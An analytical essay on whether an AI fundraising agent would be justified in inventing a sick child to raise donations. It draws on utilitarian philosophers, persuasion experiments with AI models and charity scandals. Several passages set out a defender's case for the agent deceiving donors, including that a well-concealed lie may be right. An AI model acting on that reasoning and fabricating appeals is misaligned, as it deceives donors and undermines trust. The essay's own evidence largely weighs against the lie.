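In *Utilitarianism* (1863), Mill gave two reasons for taking truthfulness very seriously. Lying weakens the liar's own feeling for the truth, and any departure from the truth makes what people say less trustworthy. Mill considered that trustworthiness the main support of social well-being, so he thought that people who lie for a present advantage usually give up something worth far more. He still allowed exceptions, chiefly when withholding a fact would save a person from "great and unmerited evil" and only a denial will keep the fact hidden. His examples were keeping information from a criminal and keeping bad news from someone dangerously ill.

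Amina's case fits part of this description, since malaria is a great and unmerited evil that threatens someone other than the liar. But a fundraiser who makes up a patient is not keeping a dangerous fact from anyone. The lie is also not the only way to help, since the true story already brings in 2,000 of the 2,400 gifts. A defender could answer that only the lie will bring in the other 400, and that Mill described the chief exception without saying it was the only one. He left the limits of such exceptions to the principle of utility.

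Mill also wanted people to recognise the exceptions and, where they could, define their limits, so that each would damage trust as little as possible. Everyone can know that it is acceptable to mislead a murderer without trusting their neighbours any less, but if everyone knew that charities were allowed to invent patients, donors would doubt the real ones. Mill's reasoning therefore counts strongly against Amina. But he judged actions by their tendency to promote happiness, so his view could still permit a charitable lie that does more good than harm.

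Hare explains why someone might follow a rule and still believe that breaking it is sometimes right. He divides moral thinking into two levels. At the intuitive level, people follow simple principles they learned growing up, such as not lying, and feel guilty when they break them. At the critical level, they work out what would be best for everyone affected, as an act utilitarian would. They need critical thinking to choose their principles and to decide what to do when two conflict.

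Hare imagines an archangel with superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, who can do everything by critical thinking. At the other extreme is the "prole", a name from Orwell's *1984*, who cannot think critically at all and has to get principles from other people. Everyone is a mixture of the two, and Hare thinks that the more closely people resemble the archangel, the more they should trust their own calculations. An AI agent told to raise as much money as possible has a reason to overrate the benefits of a lie. The archangel has no weakness of that sort, so the agent is less like the archangel than it may seem, even if it has read every donor's file.

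Hare judges a principle by how it works in the cases people are likely to meet. If seat belts make injury less likely in 95 per cent of severe collisions and more likely in 5 per cent, it is rational to wear one. In the same way, fundraisers could do best by training themselves never to deceive donors, even if an occasional lie would have done more good. The comparison is weaker if fundraisers can tell beforehand which lies are safe, because drivers can't know which kind of collision they will have. But few fundraisers could tell, because it is hard to distinguish a 1 per cent risk from a 3 per cent one.

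Hare still thinks that people should sometimes break a good principle. He imagines smuggling a young woman, Fräulein Schmidt, through the Berlin Wall in his luggage, because the East German police would otherwise force her to inform on her father. When the guards ask what is in the trunk, he lies. He feels guilty, and thinks he would be a worse man if he did not, but he is sure that he ought to lie.

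The agent's defender may say that Amina's case is similar, because the principle of not lying conflicts with the principle of helping children in danger. The main difference is what the liar knows. Hare has good reason to expect that telling the truth would deliver Fräulein Schmidt to the police, whereas the agent forecasts that 400 more people in 100,000 will give and guesses that the chance of exposure is below 1.6 per cent.

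Hare nevertheless holds that the right act is whatever the archangel would choose. He distinguishes this from the rational act, which is roughly the act most likely to be right. If the archangel would use Amina, a fundraiser who refuses may be acting rationally but still does the wrong thing. Under Hare's theory, charitable lies are therefore rare but not forbidden.

Rule consequentialists can forbid a lie even when it would have the best consequences. In *Ideal Code, Real World*, Hooker (2000) assesses rules by the expected value of nearly everyone learning them and being motivated to follow them. If nearly everyone learned a rule that let fundraisers invent patients, donors would know that a patient might be invented, so even a fundraiser with excellent judgement would gain little by lying.

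A defender might propose a more specific rule, such as one that lets fundraisers invent a patient only when the risk is below the break-even point. Hare thinks that if rules can be as specific as we like, rule utilitarianism is in effect the same as act utilitarianism, because the rules can make an exception wherever breaking them would be best. Hooker's requirement helps to prevent this, since whole populations would have to learn the rule and apply it with their usual biases. Fundraisers who had learned the break-even rule would still have to estimate the risk themselves, and they would probably underestimate it.

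A more serious difficulty is that Hooker's code also tells people to prevent disasters, even if that means breaking other rules. *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions* examines whether this clause is vague and whether that is a problem for the theory. If any preventable death counts as a disaster, the clause always applies to malaria appeals, and fundraisers may invent patients again. Donors would then have the same reason for doubt as before, so the clause must be narrower if the code is to have the best consequences. It could cover someone who lies to a boat owner during a flood to borrow the boat. A charity with one week of food left in a famine is a harder case. Such emergencies may be rare enough for donors to tolerate a lie, but every charity would be tempted to claim to face one.

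Act consequentialists object that if rules matter only because of their consequences, it makes no sense to follow one when breaking it would do more good. Hooker replies that their own view, that people should use rules to make decisions but not to judge acts, can be problematic too. For example, a charity's director might have to instruct staff never to invent a patient while believing that it was right to invent one last month.

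### Sidgwick and esoteric morality

Henry Sidgwick saw that consequentialism could lead to this position, and accepted it. In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick (1907) gave two utilitarian reasons against falsehood. It harms the people it misleads, and it reduces people's confidence in one another's word. He thought neither reason need count against a voter who lies about how he voted in a secret ballot. It may be better for the questioner not to know, and if people stop believing what voters say about their votes, the ballot is even more secret. Voters could therefore accept this exception openly. Fundraisers could not openly accept an exception for invented patients, because their appeals depend on donors believing them.

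A fundraiser might instead argue that a lie is right because few other people will tell one. Sidgwick took this kind of argument seriously, noting that a single traveller can cross a bridge that would collapse under an army. Universal celibacy would be a catastrophe from a utilitarian point of view, but one person may choose it because plenty of others want to marry, and would still want to even if everyone agreed that celibacy was acceptable. Lying is different because the general reluctance to lie depends on a belief that lying is wrong, and would fade if everyone came to think that people may lie when they like.

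Sidgwick concluded that in a society of enlightened utilitarians, nobody could justify telling a lie that they hoped others in the same position would not tell. In society as it is, he thought a conscientious person could very rarely be sure that such a lie would do no harm on the whole. But he held that an act might be right "if it can be done with comparative secrecy", even if it would be wrong to do it "in the face of the world". If the secrecy were perfect, the act might be right even if it would be wrong to recommend it in private. He added that utilitarians should keep this conclusion comparatively secret.

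Philosophers call this view esoteric morality, a term they also apply to whole theories. In *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality*, Cholbi (2020) defines a theory as esoteric if its truth would give some people sufficient reason not to believe it and rely on it in their decisions. Sidgwick thought utilitarianism might be such a theory because its calculations are so uncertain that most people could do harm by attempting them.

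A charity director who agreed with Sidgwick could use Amina, dismiss any employee who did the same, and support a regulator that punishes other charities for it. This is consistent, because blaming and punishing are also acts with consequences. Sidgwick pointed out that it may be best for one person to do something and for everyone else to condemn it. He compared this to rebellion, which many people think is sometimes necessary, although they also think governments should always resist it.

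He was less tolerant of professions that allow themselves to break ordinary moral rules. He thought an enlightened utilitarian should usually either argue openly for the exception or try to get the ordinary rule enforced, and that enforcing it would more often be right. He wrote that such exceptions, when examined, mostly turn out to serve "the convenience of individuals" more than the community. For example, Adwoa, one of the Ghanaian managers whom Mahmoud and Nang interviewed, thought that asking people's permission to photograph them was ideal but "not too convenient", because they would ask a lot of questions.

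In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, Bernard Williams made the best-known criticism of Sidgwick's position, which he called "Government House utilitarianism" after the residences of British colonial governors. On this view, an elite knows the utilitarian reasons for ordinary moral rules and can judge when to make exceptions, while everyone else follows the rules without knowing those reasons. In a charity, the elite would be the managers who know that Amina is invented, while donors would still believe that charities do not make patients up. Williams objected that this outlook is indifferent to social transparency, the ideal that social arrangements should not depend on people misunderstanding them.

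Williams thought that Hare had moved the same division inside a single person. A truthful disposition works well only if the person values truth for its own sake, yet Hare expects that person to step back at quiet moments and see truthfulness as a means to good results. According to Williams, this takes "some kind of willed forgetting". A fundraiser who worked out on Sunday evening when lying produces better results would have to put the answer out of mind on Monday morning to write to donors with a sincere commitment to honesty.

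A consequentialist can reply that an elite with secret rules is bad only if it has bad results. But Williams also thought that Sidgwick had a deluded idea of what such an elite would be like, which is a problem even if only results matter. The people who ran Barnardo's homes were an elite of this sort, since they decided among themselves which additions or subtractions of clothing were "suitable". They did not make those decisions well enough for anyone to trust a similar group with lies that nobody else can check.

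De Lazari-Radek and Singer, in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), defend Sidgwick, arguing that consequentialism does seem to imply that it is sometimes right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly. They do not recommend that people keep many moral secrets. Hooker's reply, *Publicity in morality* (2010), acknowledges that they see strong consequentialist reasons for transparency and against esoteric morality in most circumstances. But if only consequences matter, it is hard to avoid the conclusion that secrecy can sometimes make an act right, because secrecy can change the act's consequences.

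Hooker rejects it. He thinks moral rules must be suitable for everyone to know, teach to children and use to justify their behaviour to others. A rule that lets charities invent patients as long as donors never find out fails this requirement, because a charity cannot justify the lie to donors by citing a rule that works only if they don't know about it. Sissela Bok applies a similar publicity test to lies, though not for consequentialist reasons.

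Secret lies are the hardest case for a consequentialist who wants to forbid charitable lies, because most of the harm happens only if somebody finds out. Donors do not stop giving because of a deception they never discover, and other charities do not copy it. In the worked example, the expected cost of exposure falls to zero as the chance of exposure does, leaving the whole £8,000 gain. Even a secret lie may take money from equally good charities, and Sidgwick warned that concealment damages the liar's own habits of truthfulness. But if half of the £8,000 comes from other charities, the lie still leaves a gain of £4,000 to buy medicine, and someone who lies once for sick children may remain honest in everything else.

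So whether a charity is right to lie may depend on how well it conceals the lie. A consequentialist can rightly point out that nobody can be certain of keeping a secret, but this only makes justified lies rare, as Hare's argument did. Hooker's requirement does forbid the lie, but he then has to explain why a rule's suitability for public use should decide whether an act that will never become public is right, even when the act would save a child.

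Singer has applied Sidgwick's distinction to charity. In a passage from *One World* (2002), which appears in Pomona College's *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine*, he considers the objection that a moral standard that requires people to give too much may not lead them to give more, and may lead them to take other moral rules less seriously. If that is true, he writes, "we ought to advocate a less demanding morality". Advocates can ask people for less than they think is owed without deceiving anyone, as long as they don't claim that this is all people owe.

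In *Singer and the Noble Lie*, the economist Bryan Caplan notes that Singer came to suggest a rough target of 10 per cent of income, and suspects Singer of concealing a more demanding view so as not to put people off. Caplan may well be wrong, since people change their minds for many reasons. But Singer would struggle to dispel the suspicion by denying it, because someone who accepts esoteric morality might have good reasons to deny it even if it were true.

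A charity could have the same problem. Managers who agreed with Sidgwick would promise donors honesty even if they intended to break the promise when nobody could find out. Donors who knew this would have little reason to rely on the promise, even if the charity had never lied. The managers could hide their agreement with Sidgwick, but they would then be deceiving donors about that too. They could also let outsiders check every appeal against the clinics' records, but then they could no longer use Amina.

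## Whether deception raises more than honest persuasion

The first premise of the argument for using Amina is that a deceptive appeal raises more than the best honest one. Many fundraisers believe something similar. In 2022 Cameron and Kwiecien wrote that asking charities to give up incomplete, sensational or emotionally loaded appeals is "effectively to argue that NGOs should voluntarily cut their revenue". *Charity Representations of Distant Others* (Girling and Adesina, 2024) quotes the passage with approval before analysing 187 British newspaper advertisements for overseas causes.

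The passage combines three separate claims: that emotional appeals raise more than unemotional ones, that pictures of suffering raise more than hopeful ones, and that misleading appeals raise more than accurate ones. An appeal can be emotional or show suffering without deceiving anyone, so the premise needs evidence that falsehood itself raises money.

Researchers have tested how emotion and suffering in appeals affect real donations, but none of the donation experiments described below randomly gave some people a true appeal and others a false version of it. Charity Right's advertising test on Reddit came closer, but its AI images and photographs would have differed in many ways, so the test could not show whether falsehood caused any difference in results. The evidence on the effect of falsehood is therefore indirect and comes mostly from experiments in which AI models try to change people's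 minds.

### Emotion, suffering and the single child

The best-known evidence for stories like Amina's comes from *Sympathy and Callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007). The researchers paid people $5 for an unrelated survey, then invited them to give some of it to Save the Children. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger, gave $2.38 on average. Those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43. Adding accurate background to Rokia's story therefore cost the charity almost a dollar per person. This gives fundraisers a financial reason to leave the background out, which can become deceptive if readers then misjudge the situation. But the experiment did not test whether an invented child raises more than a real one.

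Later research found a much smaller effect. *The Identifiable Victim Effect* (Lee and Feeley, 2016) combined 41 results and found an average correlation of 0.05, so whether an appeal featured one identified person would explain about a quarter of 1 per cent of the variation in people's responses. The effect was larger for a photographed child in poverty, which is what the agent would be offering. *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Maier, Wong and Feldman, 2023) repeated two of the original experiments with about 1,000 people, under a plan registered publicly in advance, and found no effect. Participants only said what they would give, so this is a weaker test of real donations. But Rokia's story had originally raised twice as much as the statistics, and an effect that large should have shown up at least partly.

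In Small and Verrochi's classic study of sad pictures, *The Face of Need* (2009), people who saw a charity advertisement with a sad child gave about $2.50, while those who saw a happy or neutral child gave about $1.40. The paper's explanation is that viewers catch the child's sadness and so feel more sympathy. A charity can use this finding honestly by choosing a real photograph of a sad child, or dishonestly by telling a cheerful child to look miserable.

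The results of chatbot experiments are less clear. For *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people talk about a charity with one of eight chatbots, each of which was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. People who talked to a pessimistic chatbot felt worse, trusted it less and felt less attached to the cause, yet tended to give more. The chatbots' overall personalities made no difference to donations. Genç and colleagues also cite earlier findings that negative appeals work better with statistics and positive appeals with individual stories. If so, the agent might do better with a story about a child who recovered than with one about a child who has had a fever for three days.

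Other honest techniques can work better than emotional appeals. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) instructed AI models to use one of eight strategies to get people in Britain to sign real petitions. Giving facts about the issue raised the share who signed by 16.2 percentage points, the least of the eight. Helping people plan when and how to act raised it by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of small commitments raised it by 20.6. A strategy built on empathy and outrage fell between the facts and the commitments, so it beat the facts by at most 4.4 points. A model that could combine all the strategies raised the share most, by 23.7 points.

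### What AI fundraisers raise without permission to invent

An AI agent can often improve an appeal without inventing anything. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) compared appeals written by people with appeals written by GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model. In each of two preregistered experiments, Americans read six short social media posts, each for a different cancer charity, and divided a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. The researchers told both the human writers and the model to avoid false claims, and did not tell readers who had written each post.

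In the first experiment, with 658 readers, the human writers were students and graduates trained in behavioural science. Model-written posts received 14.2 per cent of the bonus on average, and human-written posts received 12.7 per cent. In the second, with 642 readers, the human writers were ordinary Americans competing for $10 prizes. Model-written posts received 13.3 per cent and human-written posts 10.5 per cent. The differences amount to fractions of a cent per post, but model-written posts raised about 12 per cent more than human-written ones in the first experiment and 27 per cent more in the second. Some of the extra money would probably have gone to another charity on the same page otherwise.

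People gave more in response to the model's posts than to the human ones, even though the two hardly differed in negative emotion. The model's posts were more positive in tone and used more moral language, but the comparison can't show that the tone caused the extra giving.

Caffier and colleagues also tested "falsely personalised" posts, which were written for a different kind of reader from the one who saw them. For example, an older, religious, right-wing man might see an appeal meant for a young, secular, left-wing woman. In the first experiment, these posts raised less than correctly targeted ones. In the second, they received 11.0 per cent of the bonus, about the same as untargeted posts, while correctly targeted posts received 13.7 per cent. An agent that tailors its appeals therefore needs accurate information about its donors. Despite their name, however, the posts did not test deception,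 so the results don't show whether the agent should tell donors the truth.

The largest gain for an AI fundraiser came in a contest with professionals. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a company that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The researchers paid the canvassers £140 an hour to persuade people by text chat to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. They gave the model the same task and told it to use concrete facts about what donations achieve. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the model raised it by 21.3 pence, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

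This did not test complete honesty. Models told to use facts can still get them wrong, and the researchers did not tell people whether they were talking to a person or an AI. In the petition experiments, the models also had instructions to hide that they were trying to persuade. Still, tripling what the professionals achieved did not require making up a patient.

In *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*, published in November 2026, Chen, Lin and colleagues had AI models ask people to donate part of a $2 payment to Save the Children. The instructions included "Never invent facts, numbers, ratings, or sources", and allowed a personal story only if it was true. When the researchers had the models treat each reply as the result of an action and keep their earlier reasoning, average donations rose from $0.68 to $0.76 with one model and from $0.67 to $0.69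 with another.

Much of the improvement seems to have come from asking for larger donations. Some models had opened by mentioning an amount below $1 as a small start, and that often became the final gift. Where the new method avoided this, donations were $0.16 to $0.21 higher. An AI model simulated the donors, so real people may respond differently, but a fundraiser can easily test the advice on real donors.

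Telling stories in the first person could also lead an agent to make things up. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Fundraisers* (2025) reports three experiments in which people were more willing to give when an AI fundraiser told a story in the first person, whereas human fundraisers did better in the third person. An agent could tell such a story honestly by passing on a patient's own words with her permission, but not by inventing another patient like Amina. The experiments measured only people's intentions to give, and the advantage disappeared when it was unclear who needed help.

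Someone defending deception can fairly reply that a model able to write a better true story can also write a better false one, so the comparison should be between the best true appeal and the best false appeal by the same writer. But an agent may easily compare its polished invention with whatever true story the charity already had. In the earlier example, the true story brought in 2,000 gifts and the false one 2,400. If better writing raised the true story's total by 12 per cent, the false story's lead would shrink to 160 gifts, or £3,200. If better writing raised it by 27 per cent, the true story would bring in 2,540 gifts, more than the false one. Results from ten-cent bonuses won't carry over exactly to a charity's mailing list, but they suggest that an apparent 20 per cent gain from deception could be due to a carelessly written true story.

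### Whether inaccuracy makes AI more persuasive

A deceptive appeal could still raise more than an honest one by the same writer. In the largest relevant study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 AI models, then checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made.

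Methods that made the models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be persuasive. When one version of GPT-4o was told to supply facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than an older one, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

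This could mean that false claims persuade people better. It could also mean that a model producing more claims runs out of accurate ones, and that people respond to the number of claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found more support for the second explanation. Once they accounted for the total number of claims, the number of inaccurate ones did not predict persuasion. They also tested one model, Llama 3.1 405B, with instructions to use made-up information. It was 0.73 points less persuasive than when it was told to use facts, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

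The fabrication test was weak, however, because the instruction increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The result is good evidence that permission to lie doesn't automatically make a model more persuasive. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of one carefully chosen lie, such as an invented patient designed to appeal to a particular mailing list.

In similar political conversations from the 2026 contest between AI and human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People were also very bad at noticing errors. The share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with whether they thought their partner had lied. A false claim therefore seems no more persuasive than a true one, but it also carries no penalty while nobody checks it. Lying helps only if the persuader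 can invent a claim more persuasive than the true ones available.

A persuader has stronger true arguments for some positions than for others. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and had GPT-4o argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were rated false in fact-checking. The table shows how much belief changed, on a 100-point scale, in three experiments.

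| Version of GPT-4o | False claims when arguing for the theory | Rise in belief | False claims when arguing against it | Fall in belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 26.5% | 13.6 | 11.8% | 12.1 |
| Standard, allowed to lie | 22.8% | 11.9 | 4.5% | 12.9 |
| Standard, told to be truthful | 5.9% | 4.6 | 4.0% | 11.0 |

Telling the model to be truthful made it nearly two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, but made no statistically detectable difference to how well it debunked them. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to defend. Even when it did defend the theory, its effect was only 64 per cent of the standard model's.

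An earlier experiment also shows how persuasive accurate arguments can be. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with an AI model. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of a sample of the model's claims as true. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to theories about events that are still going on.

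The malaria charity's case looks more like debunking. The medicine works and the charity delivers it, so the agent can give donors true reasons to donate. A charity whose medicine did not work would have much more to gain from lying, but the money would do no good. The consequentialist argument works only if deception greatly increases donations to a cause that deserves them, which the conspiracy experiments suggest is unusual.

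A model told to be truthful could still raise belief in false theories by paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. Even in its most accurate conversations, belief rose by about 5 points. Some of the money that apparently honest appeals raise may therefore depend on deception too.

The other reason is that changing people's minds is different from getting them to act. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant relation between how much a method increased support for a petition and how many people it got to sign. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the worst way to get signatures. A lie could in principle raise donations a lot while barely changing donors' opinions, and research on politics and conspiracy theories would not detect that effect.

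### How large the gain could be

Inventing a story has a clear advantage over finding a true one because the fundraiser can choose every detail. The advantage shrinks as the number of true stories to choose from grows. If their appeal follows a bell curve, the best of 10 stories will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Going from 1,000 stories to 10,000 adds only another 0.6. A small charity with ten usable stories could gain a good deal from inventing one. An agent with thousands of case files could probably find a real child whose story is nearly as moving as Amina's, though it would need the family's permission to use it.

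The agent would also need to know which of its invented stories works best, or it would lose much of the benefit of being free to invent them. A trial with 5,000 people per story, as in the earlier example, cannot reliably detect a gain of 20 per cent or less.

False matching offers are a harder case for the honest fundraiser, because a real match is known to increase donations. Karlan and List (2007), in *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?*, sent letters to about 50,000 previous donors to an American non-profit. Letters that offered to match gifts raised 19 per cent more per letter than those that didn't, and a three-to-one match raised no more than a one-to-one match. Donors can't tell a real match from a false one, so a charity that lied about a match could expect a similar gain.

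An honest letter may raise more if it mentions a large gift. In *Matched Fundraising* (2011), Huck and Rasul describe letters that the Bavarian State Opera sent to its audience to raise money for a children's project. When the letter didn't mention a large donor, people who responded gave about €74 on average. They gave about €92 when it offered to match every euro, and about €132 when it said only that a generous donor had already given €60,000. Opera-goers in Munich may not be typical donors, but a charity that disguises an unconditional $10,000 pledge as a match may raise less than it would by telling the truth.

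Another alternative to deception is to reach more people. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle to AI persuasion may be getting people to engage, and the AI Village agents raised only about $500 each time. In the earlier example, the lie brought in 400 extra gifts. The charity could get the same number by sending its true story to another 20,000 people who respond at the same rate.

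For a charity with good evidence and plenty of true stories, a gain from deception of a few per cent seems more realistic than the 20 per cent in the example, and it could be zero. No experiment has measured this gain directly. If it were 5 per cent, the break-even chance of exposure would be only 0.4 per cent. The gain may also fade sooner than the risk of exposure. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave people another £1 about four and a half months after the conversations, they could no longer detect that either the AI or the canvassers had affected giving.

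The gain from deception could be larger for good causes that are hard to turn into a story, such as medicine that protects children from malaria through the rainy season. The charity can photograph a child who has malaria, but it can't identify one who would have caught it without the medicine. It could invent such a child, and a defender of deception could reasonably say that donors who give because of her are responding to a real need that true stories represent badly.

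Even so, the agent has honest ways to make the need vivid. Claude Opus 4.6 beat the canvassers with an approach based on what donations achieve, which doesn't require finding a rescued child. The agent could also tell Amina's story with an honest label. Deceiving donors therefore gains at most the extra money the story raises without that label.

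## What deception does to trust

The third premise of the argument for using Amina is that the deception does less harm than the extra money does good. Most of that harm is lost trust. If donors learn that Amina does not exist, they may stop trusting the malaria charity. They may also trust honest charities less, an effect called trust spillover. And they may doubt genuine evidence of suffering, such as a photograph of a sick child, no matter who publishes it.

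The malaria charity's accounts show how many donors cancel, but not whether those donors also lose trust in other charities. If some of them give a little less to a cholera charity that never deceived anyone, the cholera charity probably never learns why its donations fell, and the malaria charity doesn't notice. Economists call a cost like this, which falls on people who had no part in the decision, an externality. A fundraiser who relies on the malaria charity's own figures will unintentionally leave it out.

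The missing costs can be larger than the recorded ones. Suppose exposure costs the malaria charity £500,000, as in the earlier example, and also reduces the £1 billion given to other charities by 0.1 per cent, or £1 million. The total cost is then £1.5 million, and the lie stops paying when the chance of exposure reaches about 0.5 per cent, rather than 1.6 per cent. Nobody could detect such a small drop in donations, because the other charities' income probably varies by more than that every year. The third premise could therefore be false without any visible sign.

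### Somaly Mam's foundation

Somaly Mam became famous for campaigning against sex trafficking in Cambodia. She wrote in a memoir that a man had sold her to a brothel when she was young. In 1996 she co-founded Afesip, a Cambodian charity that runs shelters for women and girls. In 2007 she set up the Somaly Mam Foundation in the United States to raise money for Afesip. According to The Cambodia Daily's *Somaly Mam Foundation Closes Down*, she attracted business leaders and Hollywood stars with her own story and those of girls in her care. The foundation's yearly spending rose from $348,283 in 2008 to $3.53 million in 2011.

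In May 2014 Newsweek reported that Mam had made up key parts of her life story and coached girls to lie about theirs. She resigned from the foundation that month. In June the foundation promised to relaunch under a new name, but it closed for good on 30 September. *SMF defends funding cuts to partner NGO* (Chhay and Woodside, 2014) reported that when the foundation stopped funding Afesip, it blamed a "deep reduction" in that year's donations. Lost donations were only part of the reason, since the foundation also complained that Afesip had no formal board and that Mam was still making decisions there, which an Afesip director denied.

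People in the shelters bore much of the harm. The foundation had supplied about 60 per cent of Afesip's budget, according to *Time to pick up the pieces for Somaly Mam grantees* (Santos, 2014). Afesip said the funding cut harmed 170 residents and left it unable to take in anyone else. It also dismissed 39 staff.

Mam denies having lied. Abigail Pesta, a journalist who had written about Mam before, went to Cambodia to check Newsweek's account for Marie Claire's *Somaly Mam's Story*. Three villagers Newsweek had cited told her the magazine had misrepresented them. One, the former director of Mam's school, said Mam had left after seventh grade, whereas Newsweek had reported that she graduated from high school. Newsweek had also reported that one girl was never trafficked, but Pesta saw an aid group's records stating that the girl's mother had sold her for $100 in 1997. Mam admitted mixing up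 dates and facts, and said years of abuse had blurred her memory.

This reply weakens Newsweek's case but does not disprove it. The school director had since become a guard at an Afesip property, the records did not say what happened to the girl after the sale, and Pesta acknowledged that people can change their stories. Newsweek stood by its article.

Even if Mam told the truth, the case is evidence about the harm exposure does to a charity, because donors respond to what they believe. For the same reason, a false accusation can hurt an honest charity. The charity can reduce that risk by keeping records that outsiders can check, though this is hard for someone like Mam, whose story is about her own childhood under and after the Khmer Rouge. A charity that invented Amina could produce such records only by forging them.

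The Cambodia Law and Policy Journal's *The Resignation of Somaly Mam* quotes a passage from Newsweek's article that described how much Mam had done for others and asked, "does it matter that key parts of her story aren't true?" A defender could argue on consequentialist grounds that it doesn't. If the story brought in most of the foundation's money, its exposure only ended donations that would not have existed without it, and those donations had already paid for several years of help. Columbia Journalism Review's *Somaly Mam, Nick Kristof, and journalism's hero problem* (2014) mentions the foundation's claim to have helped 100,000 women and girls.

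That figure comes from the foundation itself, and some of the donors would otherwise have given to other groups working against trafficking. The defence is also much weaker for the malaria charity. A charity founded on a false story has little honest income to lose, but the malaria charity raises money with true stories, and exposure would put that money at risk too. An established charity therefore has more reason than a new one to avoid deception.

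A charity can survive exposure, as Barnardo's homes did after their photographs were censured. The arbitrators had cleared Barnardo of stealing, and his homes did not depend on donors believing one person's life story. Either difference could explain why his charity lasted and Mam's foundation didn't, but two cases are too few to tell.

### Whether honest charities lose donors

After the foundation closed, other charities in Cambodia worried about their own reputations. "How much trust is lost toward NGOs, that's what I'm scared of," Sebastien Marot, who ran a charity for at-risk children, told The Cambodia Daily. Sen and Cuddy (2014), in *With SMF's closure, donor queries grow*, quoted a manager at another anti-trafficking group who expected small organisations to face a heavier burden. That burden would have come from having more people to help rather than from losing donors' trust.

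Charities reported less damage than they had feared. Three months after Mam's resignation, a coordinator at Alliance Anti-Traffic, which received 4.1 per cent of its funding from the foundation, told Santos that the impact was "not very deep for us". He also said trafficking might be getting less attention than a few years earlier, but did not clearly blame the scandal. The director of Afesip's separate organisation in Laos said its main donors still trusted it, partly because people there had known it for a long time.

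These interviews are weak evidence that spillover is small. People who run charities have good reason to sound confident in public when they are looking for new donors. Also, their main supporters were institutions and people who knew their work, whereas someone who gives £20 after reading a malaria charity's email may know nothing else about the charity.

The spillover to other charities could even be positive. When the foundation closed, it told its supporters to help other organisations instead, and those who did raised the income of honest charities. The overall effect depends on whether donors who switch charities give more than is lost from donors who give up on the cause, and nobody measured either amount in Cambodia.

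National surveys don't show public trust collapsing. The Charity Commission's *Public Trust in Charities 2025* reports that 57 per cent of people had high trust in charities, the same as a year before, while the share with low trust rose from 9 to 10 per cent. Average trust had stayed high since 2020. This counts against the fear that one dishonest charity could ruin trust in the rest, but a national average could hide a small loss of trust from any one scandal.

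A fall in trust may also have a limited effect on giving. In *To What Extent Is Trust a Prerequisite for Charitable Giving?* (2021), Cassandra Chapman, Matthew Hornsey and Nicole Gillespie combined earlier research and found only a modest link between trust and giving. The link was stronger for trust in a particular charity, or in charities generally, than for trust in other people. Some donors give because a friend asks, or because they care enough about a cause to risk some waste. The correlation doesn't show how much a sudden loss of trust would reduce giving, and part of it may arise because supporting a charity gives people a reason to think well of it.

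This helps the defender of deception, because it suggests that some donors stay after they lose trust. The spillover problem remains, however, because a loss of 0.1 per cent was enough to make the lie a bad bet for most levels of risk. Civil Society's *Rise in AI 'poverty porn' hurting charity sector, research warns* (2026) quotes a report in which The Saltways, a filmmaking agency, argues that "One charity's misuse becomes the sector's problem" because media coverage rarely separates one charity from another. The agency has a commercial interest in charities using real footage, and there is little evidence for so strong a claim.

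### The "Syrian hero boy" film

An exposed deception may hurt people whose true stories are hard to check more than it hurts honest charities. Nicholas Kristof, a New York Times columnist who had praised Mam, wrote afterwards that he wished he had never written about her. Columbia Journalism Review urged reporters not to abandon the subject, because many such stories are true even when survivors have no documents to prove them. If journalists demand proof after a scandal, survivors without documents may go unheard.

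A film from the same year shows this problem more clearly. In November 2014 a minute-long YouTube video appeared to show a Syrian boy getting up after gunmen had shot him and leading a girl to safety. The Norwegian director Lars Klevberg had filmed it in Malta with child actors. *Fake Syria Video* (Marsh, 2014) reports that two Norwegian public funds had given the project $54,000. Millions of people watched the video within days. *Norwegian Filmmakers Admit To Faking "Syrian Hero Boy" Video* (BuzzFeed News, 2014) recounts that an analyst at BBC Monitoring doubted the shooting was real but still felt sure the scene was in Syria. The BBC then traced the film to Klevberg, who admitted staging it.

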